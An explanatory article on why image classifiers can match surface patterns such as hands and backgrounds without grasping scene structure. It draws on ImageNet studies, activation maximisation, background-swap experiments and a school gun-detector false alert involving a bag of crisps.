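# Why image classifiers can match surface patterns without grasping scene structure

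## What does an image classifier compute, and what would it have to know about a scene?

An image classifier is a model that takes an image and returns a score for each of a fixed set of labels, such as "screwdriver", "hen" or "dome". The label with the highest score is the model's answer. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Training on labelled photographs sets the adjustable constants in that arithmetic, called weights. These classifiers label ordinary photographs with high accuracy, but they can fail when someone changes the background, replaces an object's surface texture or removes something that usually appears with it. Such failures suggest that a model can output the right label without identifying which part of the image is the object, what is behind it or who is holding it.

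Much of the research uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by noun. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly competition that made part of the collection a standard test from 2010 on. The full collection held 14,197,122 images under 21,841 concepts by August 2014. The competition used photographs from Flickr and other search engines, each with exactly one correct label from 1,000 categories. In most papers, "ImageNet" means this smaller set, which has about 1.3 million training images.

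### From pixels to label scores

Take a photograph of a woman at a workbench. She holds a screwdriver, and there are shelves behind her. Its label is "screwdriver".

The model receives the photograph as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common training size, that makes 150,528 numbers. A convolutional network (CNN) passes small filters over this grid. At each position, the filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its own weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. Each later layer of filters works on the output of the layer before it. Early layers respond to edges and simple textures (Vo, 2026, *From Pixels to Prompts*), and deeper ones respond to parts of objects. The grid shrinks between the first layer and the last. In GoogLeNet, a well-known CNN, the final grid has 49 positions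 (7 by 7), each holding a feature vector, which is a list with one number for each filter in the last layer.

A vision transformer (ViT) instead starts by cutting the image into square patches. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) used patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 196 patches at the size above. The model turns each patch into a vector and adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. In each self-attention layer, every patch then receives a weighted sum of information from all patches, with weights that depend on how well their vectors match. A patch on the screwdriver can therefore use information from a patch of shelf in the first layer. A ViT has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data, because it doesn't have the two-dimensional neighbourhood built in as a CNN does, and this takes a lot of data. When trained on ImageNet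 alone, the ViTs scored a few points below comparable CNNs, and the best model reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet only after training on much larger datasets.

Either way the model now holds a grid of feature vectors and has to turn it into one score per label. The usual method in CNNs is average pooling: take the mean of the vectors over all positions, then apply a linear classifier. Write f_i for the feature vector at position i, N for the number of positions, w_c for the weights of class c and b_c for a constant. The score of class c is

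s_c = (1/N) Σ_i (w_c · f_i) + b_c

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used this rearrangement, with a sum in place of the mean and the constant set to zero, to map the evidence for a class. The score is the sum of the contributions w_c · f_i from each position, with the same class weights applied at every position. No term identifies which positions belong to the object, and shuffling the final vectors around the grid would leave the score unchanged.

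In a made-up example, ten of the 49 positions lie on the screwdriver and contribute 3 each to the "screwdriver" score, fifteen lie on the hand and forearm and contribute 1.5 each, and the rest contribute nothing. The total is 52.5, so with b_c at zero the score is 52.5/49, or about 1.07. A second photograph has no screwdriver, but hands and forearms fill 35 positions and contribute 1.5 each. Its total is also 52.5, so it gets the same score.

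### What training rewards

Why would a hand contribute to "screwdriver" at all? The answer lies in the training objective. A function called softmax first converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

p_c = exp(s_c) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

The training loss is the cross-entropy, which for an image with one correct label y is −log p_y. If the correct label is "screwdriver" and the model gives it a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. At a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Training runs through the labelled images and repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

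*Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on what the units of a network respond to, treats the raw scores as evidence for each class and notes that the easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to make the alternatives unlikely. For an image labeled "screwdriver", the loss falls whenever that label's score rises relative to the other 999, whichever part of the picture caused the rise. If hands appear more often with screwdrivers than with most other labels, a positive weight from hand features to "screwdriver" helps lower the loss.

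The calculus makes the same point. Under average pooling, the slope of the loss with respect to the vector at position i is

(1/N) Σ_c (p_c − y_c) w_c

where y_c is 1 for the correct label and 0 for every other. The index i does not appear in it. The positions on the screwdriver and the positions on the shelves get an identical correction. Earlier layers turn that correction into different weight changes, depending on what their filters registered at each place, and this is how a network comes to respond to screwdrivers in particular. But the label supplies no separate penalty for responding to the hand.

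### Why the formula does not settle the matter

Averaging the final vectors f_i discards their arrangement, but earlier layers may already have encoded something about arrangement in them. By the last layer, f_i no longer describes only the patch of image beneath position i. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) measured how much of the image influences the features at each layer. In ResNets, a standard family of CNNs, this area grows gradually with depth. In ViTs, it covers the whole image from about midway through the network. They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that test what information a frozen model's internal features contain. In a ViT with average pooling, a probe on a single last-layer position did about as well as a probe on all positions pooled together. A vector "at" the shelves may thus carry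 information about the screwdriver, and could in principle carry information about how the hand grips it.

Many transformers do not average the patch vectors. The original ViT instead adds an extra vector, the class token, which gathers information from the patches through attention, and it computes the label scores from that token alone. The attention weights vary from image to image, so the model can draw more on some patches than on others. *Maximizing the Position Embedding for Vision Transformers with Global Average Pooling* (2025) lists Swin and CPVT among the designs that do average, and the pooled formula applies to them unchanged.

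The two methods may differ less than they seem to. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) reports that the last layer of a class-token ViT behaves much like average pooling and leaves all positions with roughly the same information. Classifying from a single patch instead of the class token still gave the right label for 75.75% of the validation images on average. Raghu and colleagues found that individual patches did poorly in their class-token models, but they trained new probes on only ten images per class, so the two tests are not equivalent. Attention lets a model weight the object more heavily, but it does not supply the missing instruction, because the training label is still one word for the whole picture.

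Networks trained without bounding boxes still learn something about where objects are. Zhou and colleagues drew boxes around the strongest regions of such a network's evidence maps, and for 37.1% of test images, none of five guesses had both the right label and a correct box. With box training, the error was 34.2% for AlexNet, an older CNN, and 26.7% for GoogLeNet, so 37.1% is a good result for a network that never saw a box. But the maps show which regions raised the score, and those regions may not match the object. For "barbell", the map highlighted the plates, and for the action "brushing teeth", it highlighted the toothbrush more than the person using it.

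### Figure, ground and scene structure

The psychology of perception helps explain what a model would have to register beyond the name. In Rubin's vase, a picture named after the Danish psychologist Edgar Rubin, a dark central region lies between two light ones, and a viewer can see a vase or two faces in profile. Peterson (2026), in *Gestalt Perception*, describes how the regions look in each case. When the central region looks like the object, the light regions seem shapeless near the border and appear to continue behind the vase. When the faces look like the objects, the dark region seems to continue behind them. The region seen as an object is the figure, and the surroundings that seem to continue behind it are the ground.

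When a viewer of Rubin's vase switches from seeing a vase to seeing two faces, the pixels stay the same, but the viewer sees the border as belonging to the faces instead of the vase. A list of the picture's colours and edges would therefore be the same for both readings. People use cues such as convexity and enclosure to decide which side a border belongs to.

The workshop photograph has many borders like this. Where the fingers cross the screwdriver's handle, the edge belongs to the fingers, and the handle continues underneath. Scene structure means which regions belong to which object, what is in front of what, and how the objects are related (held, worn, printed on). How much of it a model needs depends on the task.

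| Task | What the model must return for the workshop photograph |
|---|---|
| Image classification | "screwdriver" |
| Single-object localisation | "screwdriver", and a box around one screwdriver |
| Object detection | a name and a box for every instance of every listed category, here perhaps the woman and the screwdriver |
| Grounding | the region that fits a phrase such as "the tool in her right hand" |
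| Visual question answering | a correct answer to "What is she holding?" |

An object detector differs from a classifier in what it must output and in what its training data contain. Russakovsky and colleagues distinguish image-level annotation, which records only whether a class is present, from object-level annotation, which gives a screwdriver's position, width and height in pixels. They added the localisation task in 2011 to test whether algorithms had learned the look of the object itself and not its surroundings. Even so, bounding boxes do not record much of the scene's structure. The same two overlapping boxes could mark a woman and the screwdriver she is holding, or a woman standing behind a bench and a screwdriver lying on it.

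The last two tasks in the table are typical of a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. Vo divides such a model into a visual encoder (often a ViT), a language model and a mechanism that feeds the encoder's output to the language model. Designers often keep the whole grid of feature vectors, which a classifier would average, because detailed questions depend on where things are. The training text for VLMs can also include captions such as "a woman holding a screwdriver", which names two objects and the relation between them, while a one-word label would leave most of this out.

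### Cues, context and shortcuts

A cue is any property of an image that carries information about the label, such as outline, texture, colour or background. Context is everything in the image except the object the label names, so for "screwdriver" the hand, the bench and the shelves are context. Relying on context is not in itself a mistake, and some labels name the surroundings. For example, the competition's early category list included "New Zealand beach", which the organisers dropped in 2011 because nobody could sensibly draw a box around it.

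A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails once conditions change. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, found a likely example when the dumbbells in images generated from one of their networks came with an arm attached. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example in which every cue is known. The researchers trained a simple network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which were smaller, were at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore classify the images by shape, number of white pixels, or location. It scored very well on new images of the same kind, but fell to random guessing when the researchers broke the link between location and category.

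A test on images from the same source as the training images can fail to reveal that a classifier relies on a surface pattern, however many images it includes. Researchers normally split one collection at random into a training set and a test set, so accidental patterns in the collection appear in both. Suppose a model has to tell screwdrivers from vases, and a hand appears in 98% of the screwdriver pictures and 2% of the vase pictures. The rule "hand means screwdriver" then scores 98% on the test set. A model that recognised screwdrivers could beat it by at most two percentage points, and in practice the two might tie. In general, if two rules disagree on some share of the images from a source, their accuracies on that source cannot differ by more than that share.

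A shifted test, one whose images differ systematically from the training source, can distinguish the rules. If the test photos show screwdrivers lying on tables and vases in people's hands, the hand rule scores zero. Geirhos and colleagues cite a similar medical case. A network detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

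A test on shifted data exposes only the shortcuts that the shift breaks. Varying the size of the stars and moons would catch a model that counts white pixels but not one that relies on location. Someone also has to decide which rule the model was supposed to learn, because shape, size and location fit the training images in the toy example equally well.

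## Why can a classifier treat an object and its holder as one thing?

In 2015 Mordvintsev and colleagues generated pictures that one of Google's image networks would score highly for a chosen label. This method produced recognisable bananas for "banana" and dumbbells with muscular arms for "dumbbell".

Researchers call the technique activation maximisation. In training, the photographs stay fixed and the weights change. Here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The starting image x is random noise. The computer passes it through the network, obtains the score s_c for the class "dumbbell", and works backwards to find the slope of that score with respect to every number in the image. A positive slope for one pixel's red value means that slightly more red there would raise the score. Every value then moves a small step in the direction that helps:

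x ← x + η ∂s_c/∂x

where η sets the size of the step. The new image goes through the network and the cycle repeats. No photograph of a dumbbell enters the process, so whatever takes shape in the noise comes from the weights and from any constraints the researchers add.

Without some constraint, according to *Feature Visualization*, the result is mostly fine-grained noise that raises the network's response but resembles nothing in real photographs. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty and maximise s_c(x) − λR(x), where R(x) grows as neighbouring pixels differ more and λ sets the penalty's weight. Mordvintsev and colleagues required their images to have statistics similar to those of natural images, such as the correlation between neighbouring pixels. Other researchers shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, which suppresses patterns that raise the response only in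 one exact position.

How much we can learn from the arms depends on the choice of constraint. Some researchers use a generative model trained on real photographs, which gives the most realistic pictures. *Feature Visualization* warns that it may then be unclear which parts of a picture came from the classifier and which from the generator. A generator trained on gym photographs could add an arm on its own. A rule about neighbouring pixels contains no information about anatomy, so if the 2015 images relied only on such rules, the arms came from the classifier.

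### What the arms are evidence of

Optimising an image to raise its dumbbell score is a better test of whether the network responds to the arm than searching a photo collection for the highest-scoring images. If most dumbbell photographs include an arm, the top-scoring ones will too, even when the network responds only to the metal. Optimisation tends to produce an arm only when arm-like pixels raise the score.

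Mordvintsev and colleagues suggested that the network might never have received a picture of a dumbbell without an arm holding it. This was a guess, and their article gives no count of arms in the training photographs. If the guess was right, the training data contained no information about whether the word "dumbbell" referred to the weight or the arm. But an arm can raise the score for "dumbbell" even if many dumbbells in the training photographs appear without one.

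The pictures are weaker evidence about which features the network needs to identify a dumbbell. An image that maximises the "dumbbell" score contains things that raise it, but "dumbbell" might still score well above the other labels for a bare dumbbell on a gym floor. Testing this would require removing the arms from real dumbbell photographs and measuring how often the network's answer changes.

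Optimisation also tends to return a single extreme example, which can show something that excites a unit but give the wrong idea of what the unit responds to in general. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit in GoogLeNet whose optimised image showed eyes and downward-curving edges, as if the unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. Adding a term to the objective that rewards differences between several images optimised together produced some images without eyes and one with edges curving upwards, but they all had fur texture. Real photographs broadly confirmed that the unit responded to this texture, and one that activated it showed a spoon with a texture and colour close to dog fur.

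The dumbbell pictures leave a similar gap, because there are two quite different ways for a network to lump an object with its holder. It may have separate features for metal weights and for arms, each of which adds something to the "dumbbell" score. Or it may have features that respond to the combination, such as fingers closed around a bar, and respond weakly to either part alone. Four versions of a photograph would tell these apart: one with both the dumbbell and the arm, one with each alone, and one with neither. Then compute

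I = s(both) − s(dumbbell only) − s(arm only) + s(neither)

In one made-up example, a network's dumbbell score is 9 for an image with a dumbbell and an arm, 6 for the dumbbell alone, 3 for the arm alone and 0 for neither. The arm adds 3 points whether or not there is a dumbbell, so I, the part of the score that depends on having both together, is zero. In a second made-up example, the scores are 9, 5, 0.5 and 0. I is then 3.5, more than a third of the score for both. Only in the second example does the network literally treat the object and holder as one thing.

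The 2015 images suggest that the classifier uses combined features, but they don't prove it. If the classifier simply added up evidence from each patch, and a patch of dumbbell raised the score more than a patch of arm, the best image would be dumbbells from edge to edge, with no arms. But the optimisation takes small steps from noise and can stop well short of the best image, so a patch that started out more like skin could have become an arm even without combined features.

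### How far an arm can shift the odds

A classifier can go wrong even in the simpler case, where the clues are separate. Suppose a collection has 1,000 photographs of dumbbells and 1,000 of other things, and an arm appears in 900 of the dumbbell photographs and 100 of the others. An arm is nine times as common in the dumbbell photographs as in the others, so its presence multiplies the odds of "dumbbell" by 9. The absence of an arm is nine times as common in the other photographs (900 against 100), so it divides the odds by 9.

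Assume that the look of the object itself gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of "dumbbell", and that this evidence is independent of the arm. The two then multiply:

| Photograph | Odds of "dumbbell" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Dumbbell, judged by the object alone | 20 to 1 | 95.2% |
| Dumbbell with an arm | 180 to 1 | 99.4% |
| Dumbbell without an arm | 2.2 to 1 | 69.0% |

A softmax classifier can do this by addition. The difference between two classes' scores equals the logarithm of the odds between them, so the arm adds about 2.2 (the natural logarithm of 9) to the difference, and its absence subtracts the same amount.

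Training will favour a model that uses the arm as well as the object, because the arm improves its average predictions on this collection. With the object alone, the average cross-entropy loss on the dumbbell photographs would be 0.049. Adding the arm would lower the loss on nine in ten of these photographs and raise it on the rest, reducing the average by about 14%, to 0.042. The same holds for the other 1,000 photographs if their objects give odds of 20 to 1 against "dumbbell".

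In a shop's catalogue where no product photograph has an arm in it, the absence of an arm no longer carries any information, and the correct probability of a dumbbell is 95.2%. The model still divides the odds by 9 and gives 69%. With only two labels to choose from, it still picks the right one, but only because the dumbbell is easy to recognise. If the dumbbell is small or half hidden and gives odds of only 5 to 1, dividing by 9 leaves a probability of 36%, and the model picks the wrong label.

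The classifier can also make the opposite mistake and label another object a dumbbell because someone is holding it. Suppose a held bottle's appearance gives odds of 4 to 1 against "dumbbell". The arm multiplies the odds in favor of "dumbbell" by 9, which raises its probability to 69%. In a sharp, close photograph, the odds might have been 1,000 to 1 against, and the arm would have made no practical difference. A companion cue is therefore most likely to cause an error when the object is hard to see, as it often is in security camera footage.

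Real cues are rarely independent. A hand and a forearm nearly always appear together, so multiplying by 9 once for each would count the same evidence twice. A hand also covers part of the dumbbell's handle, which weakens the evidence from the object while adding evidence of its own. Training on labelled images doesn't assume independence, and the weights can partly adjust for these dependencies. But the adjustment is fitted to the combinations in the training photographs and may be wrong for others.

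### Companion objects across ImageNet

The dumbbell example involved only one class in one network. A well-known later example is ImageNet's category for the tench, a large freshwater fish. Anglers like to photograph their catch, so many tench pictures show a person holding the fish. Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge reported in 2019 that BagNets, networks that can only add up evidence from small patches, counted fingers against a greenish background as evidence for "tench".

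Finding such cases one at a time does not show how common they are. In *Salient ImageNet* (2022), Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi described a way to search for them across many classes. They showed people the images that most strongly activated individual units near the end of a trained network, and asked whether each unit was responding to part of the object or to something that tends to appear with it. Fingers were again among the accompanying features, this time for the class "Band Aid". The researchers then used the units' activation maps to mark the corresponding regions in many more photographs, and found that several popular ImageNet models relied heavily on the accompanying features.

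In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023), Yannic Neuhaus and colleagues tested a classifier on real photographs that contain the companion but not the object, such as a hummingbird feeder with no hummingbird. For the features they identified as harmful, the classifier often still gave the object's label, so the companion was enough to produce it. This is stronger evidence than the dumbbell images, where the arm raised the score of a picture that also contained dumbbells.

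The opposite test keeps the object and removes what usually appears with it. In *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2020), Krishna Kumar Singh and colleagues used this test on models that can give several labels to one image. They identified pairs of categories that usually occur together and found that the models recognised a category less accurately when its partner was absent. To improve accuracy on these isolated objects without losing it on ordinary pictures, they trained part of the model's features to represent a category when its usual context is absent, while the rest could use object and context together.

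### Hands that look as if they hold a gun

In April 2020, AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation in Berlin, reported that Google's commercial Vision service had labelled a hand-held thermometer a "gun" in a photograph of a dark-skinned person and an "electronic device" in a similar photograph of a light-skinned person. The two photographs differed in other ways too, but a second comparison was more controlled. Covering a dark-skinned hand with a salmon-coloured overlay changed the label from "gun" to "monocular", although the thermometer was the same. Google apologised and changed the confidence scores required for the service to return gun labels. A handful of images can't establish an error rate, but the overlay shows that the colour of the hand affected the object's label.

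Schools now use related technology on live video. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* describes systems that label each object in a frame and send images of apparent guns to people to check. These are object detectors, not classifiers, but the problem of separating an object from its holder is the same. Such systems analyse movements and situations as well as shapes. More than 600 schools use one made by Omnilert. In a press release announcing a contract with a Maryland district, the company advertised a check that recognises both a gun and "the physical behavior consistent with gun violence". If that is accurate, Omnilert chose to include the way a person holds something as a cue.

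On the evening of 20 October 2025, Omnilert's gun detection system flagged a 16-year-old student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He was holding a bag of Doritos while waiting for a lift home after football practice. Police arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed him and searched him. He later described his pose as "two hands and one finger out" (Tom's Hardware, *Cops alerted by AI gun detection system arrest high school student*, 2025).

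Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated what set off the alert. In a November 2025 report quoted by The Baltimore Banner, investigators wrote that the system "did not detect a single blue potato chip bag as a threat". The perceived threat came from the movement of the student's hand, including its position and angle. He was holding an unidentified item near his hip or pocket, and it stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, at a slight angle.

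An Omnilert spokesperson instead said that the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image made the bag look like a gun. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) also describes all alerts as based on objects, not individuals.

The accounts are compatible if the detector combines both kinds of evidence. A blurred, shiny shape might make a gun about as likely as not, and a gun-like grip would then settle the classification, as the arm did for the bottle. This is conjecture, because Omnilert has not published how its detector works, and neither the inspector general's description nor the company's establishes what features it computed. A useful experiment would be to film the same pose with an empty hand and with the bag, then film the bag lying on a bench. Omnilert's online demonstration lets people hold a realistic toy gun up to a webcam,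 but this can show how much the hand contributes only if they also try holding other objects.

The student is Black, and his grandfather believes that racial bias played a part. The inspector general's office found no bias and said that the software does not use race or gender and analyses only a moving object. But a network can respond to skin colour without being given race as an input, because the colour is in the pixels. In the thermometer case, the label changed with skin colour. To rule out this effect in the gun detector, someone would have to vary skin tone while keeping the pose, object and lighting the same.

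### Which errors were the model's?

The false alert was the model's error, but the police response also required several decisions by people. The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools, except those for the first review and the dispatch, which come from the students' legal complaint as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*.

| Time | Event |
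|---|---|
| Shortly before 7:04 p.m. | The detector flags the student; Omnilert's monitoring team reviews the image and approves the alert |
| 7:04 | The alert goes to school and police personnel |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police department official review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The school's principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
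| 7:21 | The police dispatch officers |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

So the first human check failed, and the mistake was caught at the second. Omnilert told CBS News that the image "closely resembled a gun" (*A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*), which would explain why its staff passed the alert on. The model's mistake also looks less strange because people made the same one from the same picture. But according to the complaint, the three officials recognised a bag of crisps within two minutes, so the picture apparently held enough information for a person to get it right.

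The principal acted on an alert that had already been cancelled. School officials said she did not know about the cancellation. According to the inspector general's report, this could happen because a person who zooms in on the image on a phone may overlook the text message that cancels the alert. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* also reports that the school system loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved.

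Four students who were detained that evening sued on 17 November 2026. The defendants include Omnilert, the county, the school board, the principal and police officers, and the claims include unreasonable search and seizure, false arrest and negligence. According to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*, the students want the court to bar the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and protocols. Their lawyer says the principal overrode the cancellation, which is a stronger claim than saying she missed it. No court has ruled on the claims. In a statement to WMAR-2 News, reported in *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, Omnilert apologised for what the students went through and said that a cancelled alert must stay cancelled.

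Omnilert also said there that it sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people, because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. This is a choice of threshold, and it affects how to judge the false alerts. If p is the probability that an image shows a gun, an alert makes sense whenever p times the harm of a miss exceeds (1 − p) times the harm of a false alarm. If a miss is 999 times as harmful, the threshold is 0.1%, and nearly every alert near it will be false by design. This reasoning depends on a false alarm doing little harm, which was not the case at Kenwood.

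News reports describe the false-alert rate differently. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* says the inspector general found that 99% of alerts in the county's schools were false positives. The Baltimore Banner makes the narrower claim that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 required staff to alert the police. These claims aren't equivalent, because an alert for a pistol on a police officer's belt would be correct but wouldn't require a call to the police.

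The percentage of alerts that are false is a poor measure of how well the detector tells guns from other things, because even a very selective detector gives mostly false alarms when guns are very rare. The students' lawyer estimates that the county gets 12 false alerts a day. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras, so at that rate each camera produces a false alert about once every two years. If one real gun appeared before the cameras in a year and the detector caught it, that would be one correct alert among about 4,400.

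The same arithmetic explains how a wrong alert can carry a high score. According to the complaint, the Kenwood alert had a confidence rating of 90%. If a network was trained on equal numbers of images with and without guns, a 90% score means that the evidence in the image raised the odds of a gun from even to 9 to 1. On school cameras, where perhaps one suspicious image in 10,000 shows a gun, the same evidence gives odds of about 9 to 10,000, or a probability of about 0.09%. Omnilert may correct for this difference, or its rating may mean something else. Without published details, nobody outside the company can read the 90% as the chance that the student had a gun.

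A Florida middle school went into lockdown after software from the company ZeroEyes flagged a student's clarinet as a gun. Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that the company trained its software on images of more than 100 types of firearm and that its analysts confirm alerts before notifying a school. The analysts apparently missed the error too. The principal asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon, which suggests that the student was holding the clarinet like one. But a clarinet is long, dark and thin, so its shape alone may have triggered the alert. ZeroEyes has released little data on its accuracy and has not published its detector's internals.

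Misses also need to be separated by cause. Omnilert's system was running at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 but gave no alert when a student shot and killed another student. The company told Undark that the student had not brandished the gun in view of any camera running the software. If so, the miss was due to camera coverage rather than recognition. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that firearm detection algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but that no one yet knows how valid they are in the real world.

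### A face on the side of a bus

A system can also give the holder too little weight when it labels an object, rather than too much as in the cases so far. In November 2018, a traffic camera system in the Chinese city of Ningbo wrongly identified Dong Mingzhu, the head of the appliance maker Gree Electric, as a jaywalker and put her picture on a public screen. The camera had captured her face in an advertisement on the side of a passing bus.

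The system identified the face correctly but got its relation to the vehicle wrong. The face was printed on the vehicle, so it was not evidence of jaywalking. Training a model to ignore everything around the object would have prevented the thermometer error, but it would make this one more likely, because almost all the evidence that the face was part of an advertisement lay outside the face.

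## How much does the background decide the label?

The Ningbo traffic system matched a face and apparently ignored the bus around it. Most experiments on backgrounds look for the opposite fault, where water or grass leads a classifier to name the wrong animal. Backgrounds are harder to study than hands or arms, because nearly every photograph has one and it often fills most of the frame. To measure a background's effect, a researcher needs pairs of images that show the same object against different backgrounds, and ordinary photographs don't come in such pairs. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, made them by cutting photographs apart and recombining the pieces.

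### How ImageNet-9 separates object and background

The researchers created ImageNet-9 by grouping 370 of ImageNet's categories into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each class has 5,045 training images and 450 test images, and each image has one bounding box. The GrabCut algorithm traced each object's outline, and the researchers removed bad cut-outs from the test images by hand. They then built seven altered versions of the dataset from these pieces.

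| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | unchanged | unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | black rectangle in its place | unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | strips of background in its place | the same strips, tiled over the image |
| No-FG | black silhouette in its place | unchanged |
| Only-FG | unchanged | black |
| Mixed-Same | unchanged | from an image of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | unchanged | from an image of a random class |
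| Mixed-Next | unchanged | from an image of the next class on the list |

Only-BG-T does not use a neural network to realistically fill the hole left by the removed object, because such a network might have learned to fill a gap on a flower with an insect.

Xiao and colleagues trained networks on pictures with the object removed, then tested them on the original photographs. The networks scored 42% after training with black rectangles in place of the objects, and 49% with either tiled strips or silhouettes. Guessing among the nine classes would give 11%, so the surroundings alone narrow down the label considerably.

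Some of that score may come from the hole, since its size roughly indicates the object's size. A network trained only on objects against black backgrounds still scored about 23% on the background-only images. The researchers attributed this to the size of the bounding box. A fair baseline for the 42% and 49% is therefore somewhat above 11%.

### The background gap

A network that can use backgrounds might still ignore them when the object is in view. One way to check is to cut out the object and paste it onto a random background, which lowers the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet from 96.2% to 76.3%. But some of that drop comes from the pasting itself, because cut-outs have rough edges and sometimes keep traces of their old surroundings. Even on Mixed-Same, where the new background comes from the correct class, the same network scores only 82.3%.

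Xiao and colleagues therefore measure the background gap between two sets of pasted images:

background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

For this ResNet-50, the gap is 82.3 − 76.3 = 6.0 percentage points. The network loses 19.9 points between the original photographs and the random backgrounds, but 13.9 of those are lost even when the background's class stays the same. The 6.0 is a slight underestimate of the effect of a wrong-class background, because about one random background in nine comes from the right class by chance. Correcting for this gives 6.0 × 9/8, or about 6.8 points.

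The gap depends heavily on the training data. When the researchers trained the same architecture on a larger version of ImageNet-9, with only the nine broad labels, the gap was 14.3 points. They tested two possible explanations for the much smaller gap after training on all of ImageNet. Finer labels might force a network to look at the animal, since two breeds of dog can stand on the same lawn, but splitting the nine classes into 144 shrank the gap by only 2.3 points. Adding more images of the same classes made no noticeable difference, so the cause remained an open question.

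### Two larger numbers

*Noise or Signal* is often cited for a more alarming figure. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the classifier output the background's class. This is a worst-case measure and a poor guide to how often a classifier fails on an ordinary wrong background. Suppose each object is tried on 3,600 backgrounds, one from each test image in the eight other classes. If each background independently had about a 1 in 1,700 chance of causing the error, that would be enough to produce at least one error for 87.5% of the objects.

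Real backgrounds differ widely in how much they affect the label. The most effective insect background made a ResNet-50 classify 52% of non-insect objects as insects, while most insect backgrounds caused this error much less often. The worst-case figure matters most where someone can choose the background.

The second figure is that the network needed the background to classify about 35% of images correctly. The researchers tested each image in three forms: whole, with a random background, and as background only. They counted the background as needed if the network classified the whole image correctly but got it wrong with a random background. This includes images where neither the object nor the background was enough alone.

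But a random background adds misleading evidence as well as removing helpful evidence, and the pasting also causes errors. The network, trained on the basic ImageNet-9 photographs, scored 86.0% on the originals but 73.8% on Mixed-Same, where the new background comes from the correct class. So at least 12% of the images went from right to wrong without a change in the background's class. The 35% is better read as the share of answers that become wrong when the object is cut out and pasted into a different scene. Only about 3% of the original photographs had a background that turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

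### Training on random backgrounds

If backgrounds mislead because they predict the label in training, one remedy is to remove that correlation. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on Mixed-Rand, where the background carries almost no information about the class. The table compares the network's accuracy, in percent, with that of two others.

| Trained on | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Only-BG-T |
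|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0 | 73.8 | 53.6 | 40.5 |
| Mixed-Same | 75.0 | 74.4 | 51.4 | 41.6 |
| Mixed-Rand | 73.2 | 71.3 | 71.5 | 14.6 |

The network trained on random backgrounds gains 18 points on Mixed-Rand and has almost no background gap. On background-only images, it does barely better than guessing. But it loses nearly 13 points on the original photographs, which looks like a large drop in exchange for ignoring the background.

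Most of the lost accuracy seems to come from training on crude cut-outs rather than from randomizing the backgrounds. The network trained on Mixed-Same (the middle row) also learned from pasted pictures, but their backgrounds still matched the class. It scored 75.0% on the original photographs, only 1.8 points above the network trained on random backgrounds. Better cut-outs might therefore avoid much of the loss.

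Later methods automate the procedure. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) trains a separate network to tell object from background, then swaps backgrounds to make extra training images. It reports large gains on Waterbirds, a test made by pasting birds onto land and water scenes, even when the training set contains no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water.

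### How a better model can use backgrounds more and suffer less

Among the ImageNet-trained networks that Xiao and colleagues tested, those with higher accuracy on ImageNet generally had higher accuracy on background-only images and a smaller background gap. MobileNet-v3, a small network with 67.9% accuracy on ImageNet, scored 15.7% on backgrounds alone and had a gap of 13.6 points. The most accurate of the five networks in the main comparison, at 80.0%, scored 20.6% on backgrounds alone and had a gap of 7.8 points.

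A made-up example shows how both of these seemingly contradictory results can happen. Suppose that in a weak network, the object adds 1 point to the correct label's lead over its nearest rival, and the background adds or subtracts 1.5. In a strong network, the object adds 4 and the background adds or subtracts 2. The strong network gains more from a helpful background. But when the background favors the wrong label, the weak network's lead is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so it answers wrongly, while the strong network still has a lead of 4 − 2 = 2.

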